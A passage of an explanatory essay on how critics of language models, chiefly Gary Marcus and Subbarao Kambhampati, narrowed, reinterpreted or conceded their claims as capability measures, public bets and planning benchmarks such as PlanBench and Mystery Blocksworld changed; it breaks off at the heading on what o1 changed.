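# How critics of language models revised their claims as the models improved

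## What the critics predicted, and what counts as a revision

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 could barely write a coherent paragraph. By late 2026, its successors were completing programming jobs that take a skilled person days. Throughout those years, several well-known researchers said that LLMs would remain incapable of certain things, including planning, abstraction and understanding. A few later said they had been wrong. More often, they restated the claim or disputed what the new results meant. Telling which of these happened in a given case takes some care.

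### How developers make these models

Training starts with text that software has cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training program then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After trillions of these adjustments, the network can continue almost any text fluently. Developers call this stage pre-training. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2025) credits this method with producing the original ChatGPT in 2022.

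Scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, training data and computing power without changing the basic design. The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters; GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion and worked in much the same way. Errors in predicting the next token fell smoothly as the models grew, and many people at the AI companies came to expect that further growth would bring further abilities. Much of the criticism was directed at that expectation, so it matters that the way developers improved the models later changed.

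In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model. Developers make such a model by training a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The model writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, and then an answer. When the answer is right, training makes the kind of text that led to it more likely. Nobody has to write or rate solutions by hand, so developers can do this on a very large scale. The finished model can also use more computing power on a hard question by writing a longer trace.

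OpenAI did not publish the details of o1, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had built a reasoning model, R1. According to Raschka, turning DeepSeek's ordinary model V3 into R1 cost an estimated $294,000 in further training, compared with about $5 million for the final training run of V3. The usual view is therefore that a reasoning model is a language model with additional training, though some critics do not accept this.

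### How far the models have come

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can do. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, records how long they take, and runs models on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the human working time at which a fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, which the model itself usually finishes much faster. The journalist Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next round of measurements in November 2026,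 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's account of those measurements, which is that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about one working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since o1, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

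These numbers have wide margins. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks and too few remained to show where it would fail. The more serious limit is that both measures rely on well-specified tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The same month, Epoch gave six models real work from its own office. Epoch AI's publications list, *Our latest work*, records that none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee. The technology writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real research than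 METR's chart suggests. The evidence for fast progress on self-contained technical work is strong, but how far that progress extends to messier work is still disputed.

### The critics and their claims

The critics make different claims. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, holds that scaling language models will not produce general intelligence, and that AI needs explicit symbols and rules alongside neural networks. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, says that language models cannot plan. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzle tests, says that language models lack fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar kinds of problems without relying on stored skills. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors argue that a system that learns only from the form of text cannot learn its meaning.

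Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, thinks text records too little about the physical world for a machine to learn from. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects that language models imitate what people have written rather than learn from the results of their own actions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues more broadly that technologies arrive later than their promoters promise, and since 2018 he has made predictions with specific dates.

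Other skeptics met a result they could not easily dismiss. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, long believed that programs like these were nowhere near real thought. The economist Bryan Caplan bet in 2023 that AI would not reliably earn A's on his exams before 2029. Another economist, Daron Acemoglu, questioned AI's usefulness more than its ability. He calculated in 2024 that it would add only modestly to productivity over ten years.

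### What a claim needs before anyone can test it

Several of these statements are hard to check as they stand. To test "Language models cannot plan," for example, one has to know which systems it covers, what task counts as planning, how well a system has to do, and by when.

The kind of system matters because "language model" has meant different things since 2019. It can mean a network that has only been pre-trained, a chatbot, a reasoning model, or a model inside a harness, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and checks. A critic who was writing about pre-trained networks is not necessarily wrong if a model in a harness does what the critic said language models could not do.

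The task can be narrow or broad. Planning can mean stacking a few blocks in a given order or running a building site. Researchers like the narrow version because they can score it, but success at it does not establish the broad ability. Failure is stronger evidence about the broad ability, since a system that cannot stack blocks on paper is unlikely to manage a building site.

The required success rate affects verdicts more than one might expect. METR's best-known figures are for tasks that models complete half the time. Its figures for 80% success are much lower, though they grow at a similar rate. A critic may reasonably want 99%, but current tests can hardly measure that. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks.

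A claim that models "cannot" do something, with no date, may describe the systems that existed at the time or all future ones. If it covers all future systems, one clear success refutes it, while "not for a long time" is almost impossible to refute. Caplan's bet and Brooks's lists are easier to judge than most of the other predictions because they name a year.

### Five responses to a contrary result

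When a result seems to contradict a critic's claim, the critic may make a *concession*, saying that the claim was wrong. In a *narrowing*, the critic keeps the claim but applies it to fewer systems or tasks. In a *reinterpretation*, the critic accepts the result but denies that it shows the ability in dispute. In a *change of objection*, the critic sets aside the old criticism and raises another, such as cost or reliability. In a *reaffirmation*, the critic repeats the claim unchanged, with or without arguing that the result does not affect it.

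None of these is a fault in itself. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised the care METR had taken in collecting tasks for its first chart, but rejected the premise that human working time is a sensible scale for what an AI can do. That is a respectable reinterpretation, since METR itself warns against reading a two-hour horizon as the ability to do any two-hour job. A critic who stated the limits of a claim before the result came in can repeat them afterwards without revising it, but limits first stated afterwards count against the critic because they weaken the claim, whether or not the critic admits it.

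Kambhampati's claim that language models cannot plan is an example. A week after OpenAI released a preview of o1, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* ("LRM" stands for large reasoning model) that the preview solved 97.8% of a set of small block-stacking problems. The best ordinary language model had solved 62.6%. Did this result refute the claim?

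o1 is a counterexample if the statement covered every system with a language model at its core and the standard was a high score on that test. If the statement covered only models without the extra reasoning training, o1 is not a counterexample, and the statement's truth depends on whether 62.6% is high enough to count as planning. If "plan" meant producing plans that are guaranteed to be correct, o1 fails like the other models, because it offers no such guarantee.

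The paper contains several of the five responses. Its title reaffirms the claim for ordinary models. It generously calls o1's score a "quantum improvement" and treats the system as "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs", so the claim doesn't cover it. It then turns to cost and the missing guarantees. A month later, in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) proposed a remedy for the missing guarantees, an outside program that checks o1's plans before anyone relies on them.

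There is a real argument for placing o1 outside the claim. Valmeekam and colleagues thought of ordinary models as retrieving text that resembles what they have seen, whereas training on checked answers rewards getting the problem right. They also had to guess at how o1 worked, since OpenAI would not say. The case against placing it outside grew stronger once DeepSeek published its method. R1 is V3 with further training, and in the table from Epoch AI R1 scores 140 and V3 scores 133, a gap worth about half a year of progress at the recent pace. That is a large step for one model, but it does not look like the arrival of a different sort of machine. R1 can be reconciled with a claim about how developers train a network, but much less easily with a claim about what such a network could ever learn to do. Deciding which claim Kambhampati had been making requires checking what he wrote before September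 2024.

### Forecasts, capabilities and danger

A critic can give up a claim of this kind and still expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, to be decades away. Planning may never have been the main obstacle. Someone may also consider language models a dead end and still expect AGI soon, because researchers might find another method. A forecast of AGI depends on the definition and on discoveries that no test of a present model can reveal. So a critic who brings a forecast forward by ten years has not necessarily conceded anything about what language models can do.

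A critic's view of how dangerous language models are does not follow from their view of what the models can do. A sceptic about capability may have good reason to want regulation, because an unreliable system can do harm if enough people trust it. When Marcus urged US senators in May 2023 to regulate AI, he was not retracting anything he had said about the limits of language models. Another sceptic may conclude that there is little to worry about. LeCun doubts language models and has also dismissed fears that AI will wipe out humanity. Hofstadter's views on the two questions changed together. In 2023 he changed his mind about what the models could do and openly expressed alarm.

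## Gary Marcus: scaling language models will not produce general intelligence

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, has criticised neural networks since the 1990s. He thinks that AGI is possible and that language models have some use. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports that he told an audience that language models would probably never deliver the revolution their developers had promised, but that AGI could.

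The strongest version of Marcus's argument is that a neural network handles new cases well when they resemble its training examples and badly when they don't. More data and bigger networks widen the range of cases it can handle, but the world keeps producing cases outside that range. He concludes that general intelligence needs something that also works on unfamiliar cases, which for him means explicit symbols, rules for manipulating them, and a model of how the world works.

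### Training on even numbers

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Marcus (2018) listed ten problems with the neural networks of the time and traced many of them to one weakness. The networks could interpolate between the examples they had seen, but they could not extrapolate beyond them.

He illustrated this with a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to output the number they were given. The networks received each number in binary, with one node per digit, and he trained them only on even numbers. They could then copy some even numbers that were not in the training data, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15, for instance, a network would output 14.

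Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so the node for the last digit was never on during training, and the network learned to leave it off. With the last digit off, 15 (1111) becomes 14 (1110). Adding more nodes or layers did not help.

Researchers call this kind of problem *distribution shift*, which occurs when the cases a system is used on differ systematically from the ones in its training data. Marcus sees an advantage in symbols because a variable can stand for any number, so a one-line computer program that returns whatever it receives does not have this problem.

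Larger and more recent systems had similar weaknesses. Marcus cited work by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who took passages from a reading test and added one misleading sentence to each. Average accuracy across sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. Marcus called deep learning one tool among many and wanted to combine it with symbolic methods in hybrid systems, now usually called neurosymbolic.

Nothing in the experiment's training data showed that the last digit mattered, and a network that had also seen odd numbers would not have made the mistake. AI companies took roughly this approach with language, training on so much text that fewer and fewer questions fell outside it. Marcus did not expect this to achieve much, and thought that widening the training data was more useful for images than for language. He also wrote that deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions such as whether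 you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Chatbots now routinely answer such questions, so this is probably the paper's clearest mistake. In his defence, nine of the ten problems have "thus far" in their headings, which limits the claims to deep learning at the time.

### The case against scaling

Marcus applied the argument to language models in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay in Nautilus. GPT-3 was then the best-known model. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given it a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies.

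OpenAI's researchers used the term "scaling laws" for the steady gains that came from increasing model size and data. Marcus objected that these were gains in predicting words, which is not the same as comprehension. He also argued that the laws were only observations, like Moore's law in computer chips, and could stop holding. He pointed to research on models larger than GPT-3 in which scaling had started to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

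Marcus cited a 2021 competition to play NetHack, an old computer game that generates a new dungeon each time, as evidence that symbolic methods could do better. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by about three to one. Marcus suspected that this was because players cannot memorise a newly generated dungeon in advance.

In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus described the essay as being about why scaling would not lead to AGI. Much of it was, but it also said that deep learning might already be running into limits. That claim has held up poorly. GPT-4 arrived a year after the essay, and even models without reasoning training kept improving on Epoch AI's index.

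Marcus's longer-range claim has held up better. By the end of 2024, as he noted, many people in the industry were saying that scaling alone was bringing smaller returns. Developers had started to rely on reasoning training as well as scaling. In February 2025 he published a commentary, listed on Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page, whose title stated that "pure scaling" had failed to produce AGI.

The word "pure" makes the claim hard to refute, because no leading developer now depends on scaling alone and almost any success can be credited to something else. Scaling is also still useful. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes OpenAI president Greg Brockman as saying in 2026 that better pre-training makes all the later steps easier.

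### The examples that stopped working

Marcus's critics complain that the mistakes he points to keep disappearing. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, the blogger Scott Alexander observed that Marcus had published lists of flaws in the GPT models and that later versions soon fixed most of them.

Marcus granted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly. But he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem, a lack of "cognitive models of the world", had gone away. He thought the main change was that the newer models had been trained on more data about how people use words.

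Marcus had offered the mistakes as evidence that a world model was missing. If they are, then success on the same kind of question must be at least weak evidence against that claim. Unpublished questions are a better test, because a model can get a famous example right without having learned anything general. Failures have become rarer on several tests of this kind too.

Marcus's remaining reply is that the models are still unreliable. He was already complaining about GPT-3's unreliability in 2022, so he did not invent this standard after the fact. But his claim has gradually changed from "the models get this wrong" to the much weaker "the models sometimes get things wrong".

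### The offers to Elon Musk

Marcus has also put money on his views. In 2022 Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered him a $100,000 bet. He defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's, and predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to do these five things:

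- watch a film and say accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a symbolic form that a computer can check

Musk would win if AI managed three of them. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the stake (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). Within a week others had brought the total to $500,000, but Musk had not replied. In June 2024 Marcus added a note that a single system had to do all three tasks. This requirement makes the bet harder for Marcus to lose, but it is a natural reading of "general", and he added it before anyone claimed to have won.

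A second offer followed when Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Marcus reported in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh had proposed raising the stake to $10 million. The bet was very safe for Marcus and Hankejh because, as Marcus explained in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, they would only have had to find one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not. Musk did not accept this offer either.

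### The wager with Miles Brundage

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI after six years, did accept a bet. He and Marcus set out ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At face value, these odds make sense for Brundage only if he thinks he has a better than 91% chance of winning.

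A panel of judges whom both men accept will decide. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but some tailoring is allowed for each task, using roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can count even if nobody has attempted it commercially, as long as the judges think it was feasible.

In September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. The table's last column is a rough estimate from related results, and the judges may disagree with it.

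| Task | In the 2022 offer to Musk? | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, with its jokes and plot twists | Yes, in simpler form | Undecided; needs reliable answers about unseen films |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Yes | Undecided, but forecasters expect success before 2030 |
| Write obituaries of newspaper quality without obvious inventions | No | Undecided; depends on eliminating invented facts |
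| Learn almost any new video game within hours | No | Strong results on small test games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | No | Undecided; depends on eliminating invented cases |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Yes | Long programming jobs now possible, but not reliably |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No | Apparently far off |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No | Apparently far off |
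| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | No | Arguable, because of recent mathematics |
| Convert arbitrary proofs into checkable form | Yes | Probably close |

The result for games comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that a player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. On 96% of the levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester. The bet covers almost any new video game, including ones far larger and messier than these.

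Progress has been fastest in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*, a late November 2026 issue of his AI newsletter, that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that OpenAI used Astra to formalise another model's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

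These feats suggest that converting proofs is within reach, though a proof that a model helped to write may be easier for it to formalise than someone else's. Marcus and Brundage later specified that the judges would choose 20 papers, from different areas, that rely mostly on results already in formal libraries, and that the AI would have to convert all 20 correctly.

The task about discoveries could decide the bet. Brundage needs eight successes and only seven tasks lie outside books, screenplays and discoveries, so he must win at least one of these three. Mowshowitz still finds AI "remarkably bad" at writing. If AI fails at both books and screenplays, Brundage would need the discovery task and all seven others. The judges would have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts as a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery and whether a human co-author means too much human involvement. More candidate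 discoveries may come. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #191* that 58% of Anthropic's staff expect Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, although they are hardly neutral observers.

In an early snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance. On a related question on the same page, they gave a 96% chance that more than two of the achievements Marcus had proposed would happen before 2030. Based on these forecasts, Marcus should beat Brundage but would probably have lost a bet with Musk.

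### Sixteen out of seventeen

Marcus also publishes predictions every year. His list for 2025 had 25 predictions, 17 made with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. After the year ended, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct but did not say which one he had missed.

A few of Marcus's predictions were specific enough to be proved wrong. He said that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce, and nothing on that scale happened. In October 2026, in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) still called the effects on employment more modest than some people had expected. He also said there would be no AGI in 2025. Even Brockman, who personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, suggested that it might be Astra, which came out in September 2026 (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Marcus also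 predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the Brundage tasks, but he scored that prediction himself.

Some of Marcus's other predictions were almost certain to come true. He predicted that hallucinations and reasoning errors would "continue to haunt" generative AI, that copyright lawsuits would continue and that power consumption would rise. The prediction about hallucinations would have been informative if he had given an error rate.

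His prediction about agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own, falls in between. He wrote that agents would be far from reliable, "except possibly in very narrow use cases". GPT-5 could do three-hour programming tasks about half the time, so he can fairly count the prediction as correct. But if programming agents had turned out to be reliable, he could have called programming a narrow use case and still claimed to be right.

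The tally shows that Marcus predicted 2025 much better than Musk did. It is weak evidence for his theory, because someone who expected rapid progress from language models could have made most of the same predictions. In his most impressive forecast, one of two he made with low confidence, he suggested that 2025 might bring models like o1 that were very good wherever developers could create high-quality synthetic data and only slightly better elsewhere, rather than a huge leap in every area. METR and others later found a similar pattern.

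Marcus has admitted some mistakes. Reviewing 2024, he wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", who had valued OpenAI at over $150 billion. He also gave himself only partial credit for calling 2024 the year of AI disillusionment.

His list for 2026 is shorter and mostly vaguer:

- **No AGI in 2026 or 2027.** Marcus doubted that many people would still publicly disagree. By September Brockman and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, had both done so. The AGI Society points out that neither named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. The forecast itself still looks defensible, but it may never get a clean verdict.
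- **Household robots will be "all demo and very little product".** Marcus cited damning reviews of an early prototype. He gave no figure for sales or for homes with a working robot, so it is unclear how much product would prove him wrong.
- **Work on world models and neurosymbolic AI will escalate.** Almost any increase would satisfy this.
- **2025 will turn out to have been the peak of the bubble.** This looks doubtful. Mowshowitz, in *AI #190*, reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A couple of weeks later, Mowshowitz, in *AI #192*, reported that the company had filed to go public and arranged $63 billion in new debt for chips. The market did fall sharply in November. If that was the start of a collapse, the peak was more likely in 2026.
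- **The backlash against AI will grow and become an issue in the midterm elections.** The same October newsletter has a section on how much Americans dislike AI, which fits the first half of the prediction. Marcus also thought that Trump "may eventually" distance himself from AI, which has no deadline.

He also expected these predictions to be less accurate than the previous year's, because researchers had become more open to new ideas and this could lead to real progress.

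### Marcus and the models of 2026

By February 2026 some academics were arguing that AGI had already arrived. Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that doing well on benchmarks does not amount to general intelligence, because each benchmark measures particular abilities under controlled conditions.

In May METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview. ClawdBytes' *The Great Benchmark Freakout* (2026) describes the model as able to do software tasks that take people 16 hours. Many people online were alarmed, but Marcus (2026) objected in *PLEASE DO NOT PANIC about the Mythos/METR graph* that the chart showed success only half the time. According to PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus*, a summary of his later essay "Misplaced panic over AI progress", he also argued that the tasks were all in software and that the gains might come from symbolic tools rather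 than from scaling.

The point about software is a good one, because models have done poorly on messier work. The point about the success rate is weaker. METR's 80% horizons grow about as fast as its 50% horizons, so under a stricter standard models reach each task length later, but the trend remains. In his argument about symbolic tools, Marcus accepts the progress and disputes only its cause. In the same posts he called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, a real advance.

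Marcus responded more warmly to Astra. On the day of its release he wrote, in a note he labelled very tentative, that it looked like a genuine advance. ARC Prize had found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing the rules down in a shorthand of its own. Marcus had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade and found this "extraordinarily vindicating". He still denied that success on ARC-AGI-3 proved AGI. He thought the key question was how robust the new ability was, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

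Astra's behaviour supports Marcus's view that symbols are useful for dealing with new situations, but gives less support to his view of where they have to come from. In 2018 and 2022 he argued that engineers would need to join symbolic machinery to neural networks, because networks alone would not be enough. If Astra's network learned to write and use these symbols through training, then deep learning produced what he thought it lacked. OpenAI has not explained enough about how the system works for outsiders to be sure.

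Three days after the release, Huang declared that AGI had arrived. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Marcus accused Huang of offering no evidence or definition, then turned to the ten tasks of the Brundage bet. Forrester considers this moving the goalposts, because several of the tasks seem to require more than human-level ability.

The tasks were nearly two years old, so Marcus did not make them up in response to Astra, but they are a poor test for ruling out generality. He and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but they did not say that fewer would rule it out. Most people could not write an Oscar-calibre screenplay either. The definition he had offered Musk, which made a comparison to ordinary human reliability, would have been a better test.

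### What he conceded, narrowed and kept

Marcus has conceded that he misjudged investors, that models improve on individual examples, and that Claude Code and Astra are real advances, but none of these concessions affects his central claim.

Marcus's claim has become narrower. In 2018 he was writing about deep learning in general and thought common-sense questions were essentially outside its scope. He now targets pure scaling. He has made an exception for hybrid systems from the start, so he can fairly invoke it, but he now applies it very broadly. Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) reports an interview from November in which he counted even the conventional software around a language model as neurosymbolic AI.

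Marcus still claims that scaling alone will not produce AGI, that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2027, and that neural networks become unreliable far from their training data. Astra's results on unfamiliar games are the most direct challenge so far to the third claim. Marcus correctly replies that nobody yet knows how far Astra's ability extends, though more testing could settle the question.

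## Subbarao Kambhampati: language models cannot plan

Subbarao Kambhampati had published on automated planning for three decades when he and his students began testing GPT-3 in 2022. His field already had a strict definition of a plan, a set of standard problems and software that could check the answers, so his claim is easier to test than most others. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) stated the strongest version of it in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, writing that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". They added that the models could still be very useful to other programs that plan.

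### What counts as a plan

A planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is a list of the facts that are true at a given moment. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and the goal is true at the end. Researchers write planning problems in a formal language called PDDL, so a program can check any proposed plan step by step.

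The classic practice problem is Blocksworld, in which one hand moves blocks around a table. The hand can hold one block at a time, and it can only lift a block that is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. Suppose that a red block is on a blue block and a yellow block stands beside them. The goal is a single tower with blue on yellow and yellow on red. Six steps are enough:

| Step | Action | Preconditions | Main effects |
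|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift red off blue | Red is on blue and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds red; blue is clear |
| 2 | Put red on the table | The hand holds red | Red is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up yellow | Yellow is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds yellow |
| 4 | Put yellow on red | The hand holds yellow; red is clear | Yellow is on red; the hand is empty |
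| 5 | Pick up blue | Blue is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds blue |
| 6 | Put blue on yellow | The hand holds blue; yellow is clear | Blue is on yellow, which completes the tower |

The order matters. If you put blue on yellow first, you can no longer pick up yellow to put it on red. If you put yellow on red while red is still on blue, blue ends up at the bottom of the pile. Either way, you have to undo something you had already achieved.

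Kambhampati considers these interactions between subgoals the hard part of planning. He argued that many papers claiming language models could plan had shown only that the models could supply a lot of information about the subject. A model can write a sensible-looking wedding plan because its training text covers many weddings, and nobody checks whether each step makes the next one possible.

### PlanBench and the renamed blocks

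In June 2022 Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues published the group's first test, in *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. GPT-3 did badly on its seven kinds of task, all set in Blocksworld. They later expanded the test into a benchmark, *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), which has 600 Blocksworld problems with a few blocks each and a second domain in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. The model has to produce plans, check other people's plans, predict the result of a series of actions, and replan after something unexpected happens. The prompt always states the rules, so the model doesn't need to know them beforehand.

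PlanBench also includes Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules of Blocksworld but changes the names. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". Another version uses random strings of letters and digits. Conventional planning programs treat names as arbitrary labels, so they do equally well on every version. Drew McDermott had introduced this renaming at the 1998 International Planning Competition to check that the competing programs worked in any domain.

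Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, explained the renaming with an old interview question, "Why are manhole covers round?" The first candidates to hear it may have had to think, but now a correct answer mostly shows that a candidate has studied lists of interview questions. A language model is trained on far more text than those lists contain, and renaming makes what it has retained about stacking blocks much less useful.

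In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 600 plain problems without worked examples, and it solved 210. With the misleading names it solved one, and with random strings it solved none. Its errors on the plain problems went beyond illegal moves, since about 39% of its plans missed the goal even when the group ignored preconditions and unwanted side effects. Of 50 people who each tried one of the plain problems, 39 succeeded.

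The volunteers didn't try the renamed version, and people might also struggle with an instruction to attack an object to bring about "pain". But unfamiliar words were only part of GPT-4's difficulty. When the group later gave it a full translation back into blocks and tables, GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the renamed problems.

GPT-3 solved 6 of the 600 plain problems after seeing a worked example, and 122 after further training on 1,000 solved problems. Valmeekam and colleagues considered this a limited improvement, and Kambhampati argued that such training only turned planning into a memory task. The result deserved more attention than the group gave it, because a twentyfold increase from a modest amount of training might also have been a sign that better training could improve planning much more.

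### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati argued that language models do "approximate retrieval". They reconstruct likely text one word at a time and blend pieces from different sources, whereas a database returns exactly what someone stored in it. This makes language models both inventive and prone to error. On this account, GPT-4 could solve some ordinary block problems because its training text contained many like them, but it failed on the renamed ones because it had little to retrieve.

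He and his colleagues also made an argument about computing time. A language model spends the same amount of computation on each token, however hard the question is. Some yes-or-no questions in logic require an unpredictable amount of work, so a model that answers immediately with one word can't be working them out. They excluded step-by-step prompts and training in a footnote, saying that these change the original prompt or training. The argument is much weaker against reasoning models, whose traces get longer on harder questions.

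Many researchers hoped that a model could correct its own mistakes, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Kambhampati replied that checking is easier for systems that work out their answers, but there is no reason to expect the same of a system that retrieves them. On PlanBench, GPT-4 passed 352 of the 600 plan-checking tests, which is better than its planning score but far from reliable.

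The group also tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, a puzzle in which connected points must have different colours. Letting GPT-4 criticise its own answers made its results worse, because it sometimes failed to recognise a correct colouring and replaced it with a wrong one. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) reported that self-criticism also led to worse plans than criticism from a reliable external program. These experiments mostly concern GPT-4, and researchers have continued to work on self-criticism, for instance in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025).

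### The LLM-Modulo proposal

Kambhampati proposed having external checkers, called critics, evaluate the language model's plans. In an LLM-Modulo system, the model receives a problem and suggests a plan, and each critic checks the plan for a different kind of fault. If a critic finds one, the system adds its feedback to the prompt and has the model generate another plan. The loop ends when a plan passes every check or the system runs out of attempts.

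Valmeekam and colleagues had tried a simple version in 2023, using a program called VAL as the only critic. They took 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed in each domain and allowed it up to 15 rounds of feedback. It then solved 41 of the block problems and 35 of the delivery problems, but only 5 of the renamed block problems, which suggests that even a perfect critic can't help much if the model rarely produces a good plan.

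They automated the feedback partly to avoid the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues. Similarly, someone who keeps telling a chatbot to try again until it gets the right answer may be supplying the knowledge the chatbot lacks.

Any plan that an LLM-Modulo system outputs is correct according to the problem description its critics check plans against, but somebody has to provide that description. This is easy for block stacking, but for a business trip or a building site it could be most of the work, and an error in the description could let a bad plan through. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that language models can help here too, by drafting a description for people to correct.

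Kambhampati and his colleagues claimed that a language model working alone could not reliably produce a valid plan or tell whether it had done so. This position was always milder than the slogan "LLMs can't plan". They even complained that researchers who used language models only to translate problems into PDDL were wasting the models' ability to suggest ideas.

### What o1 changed

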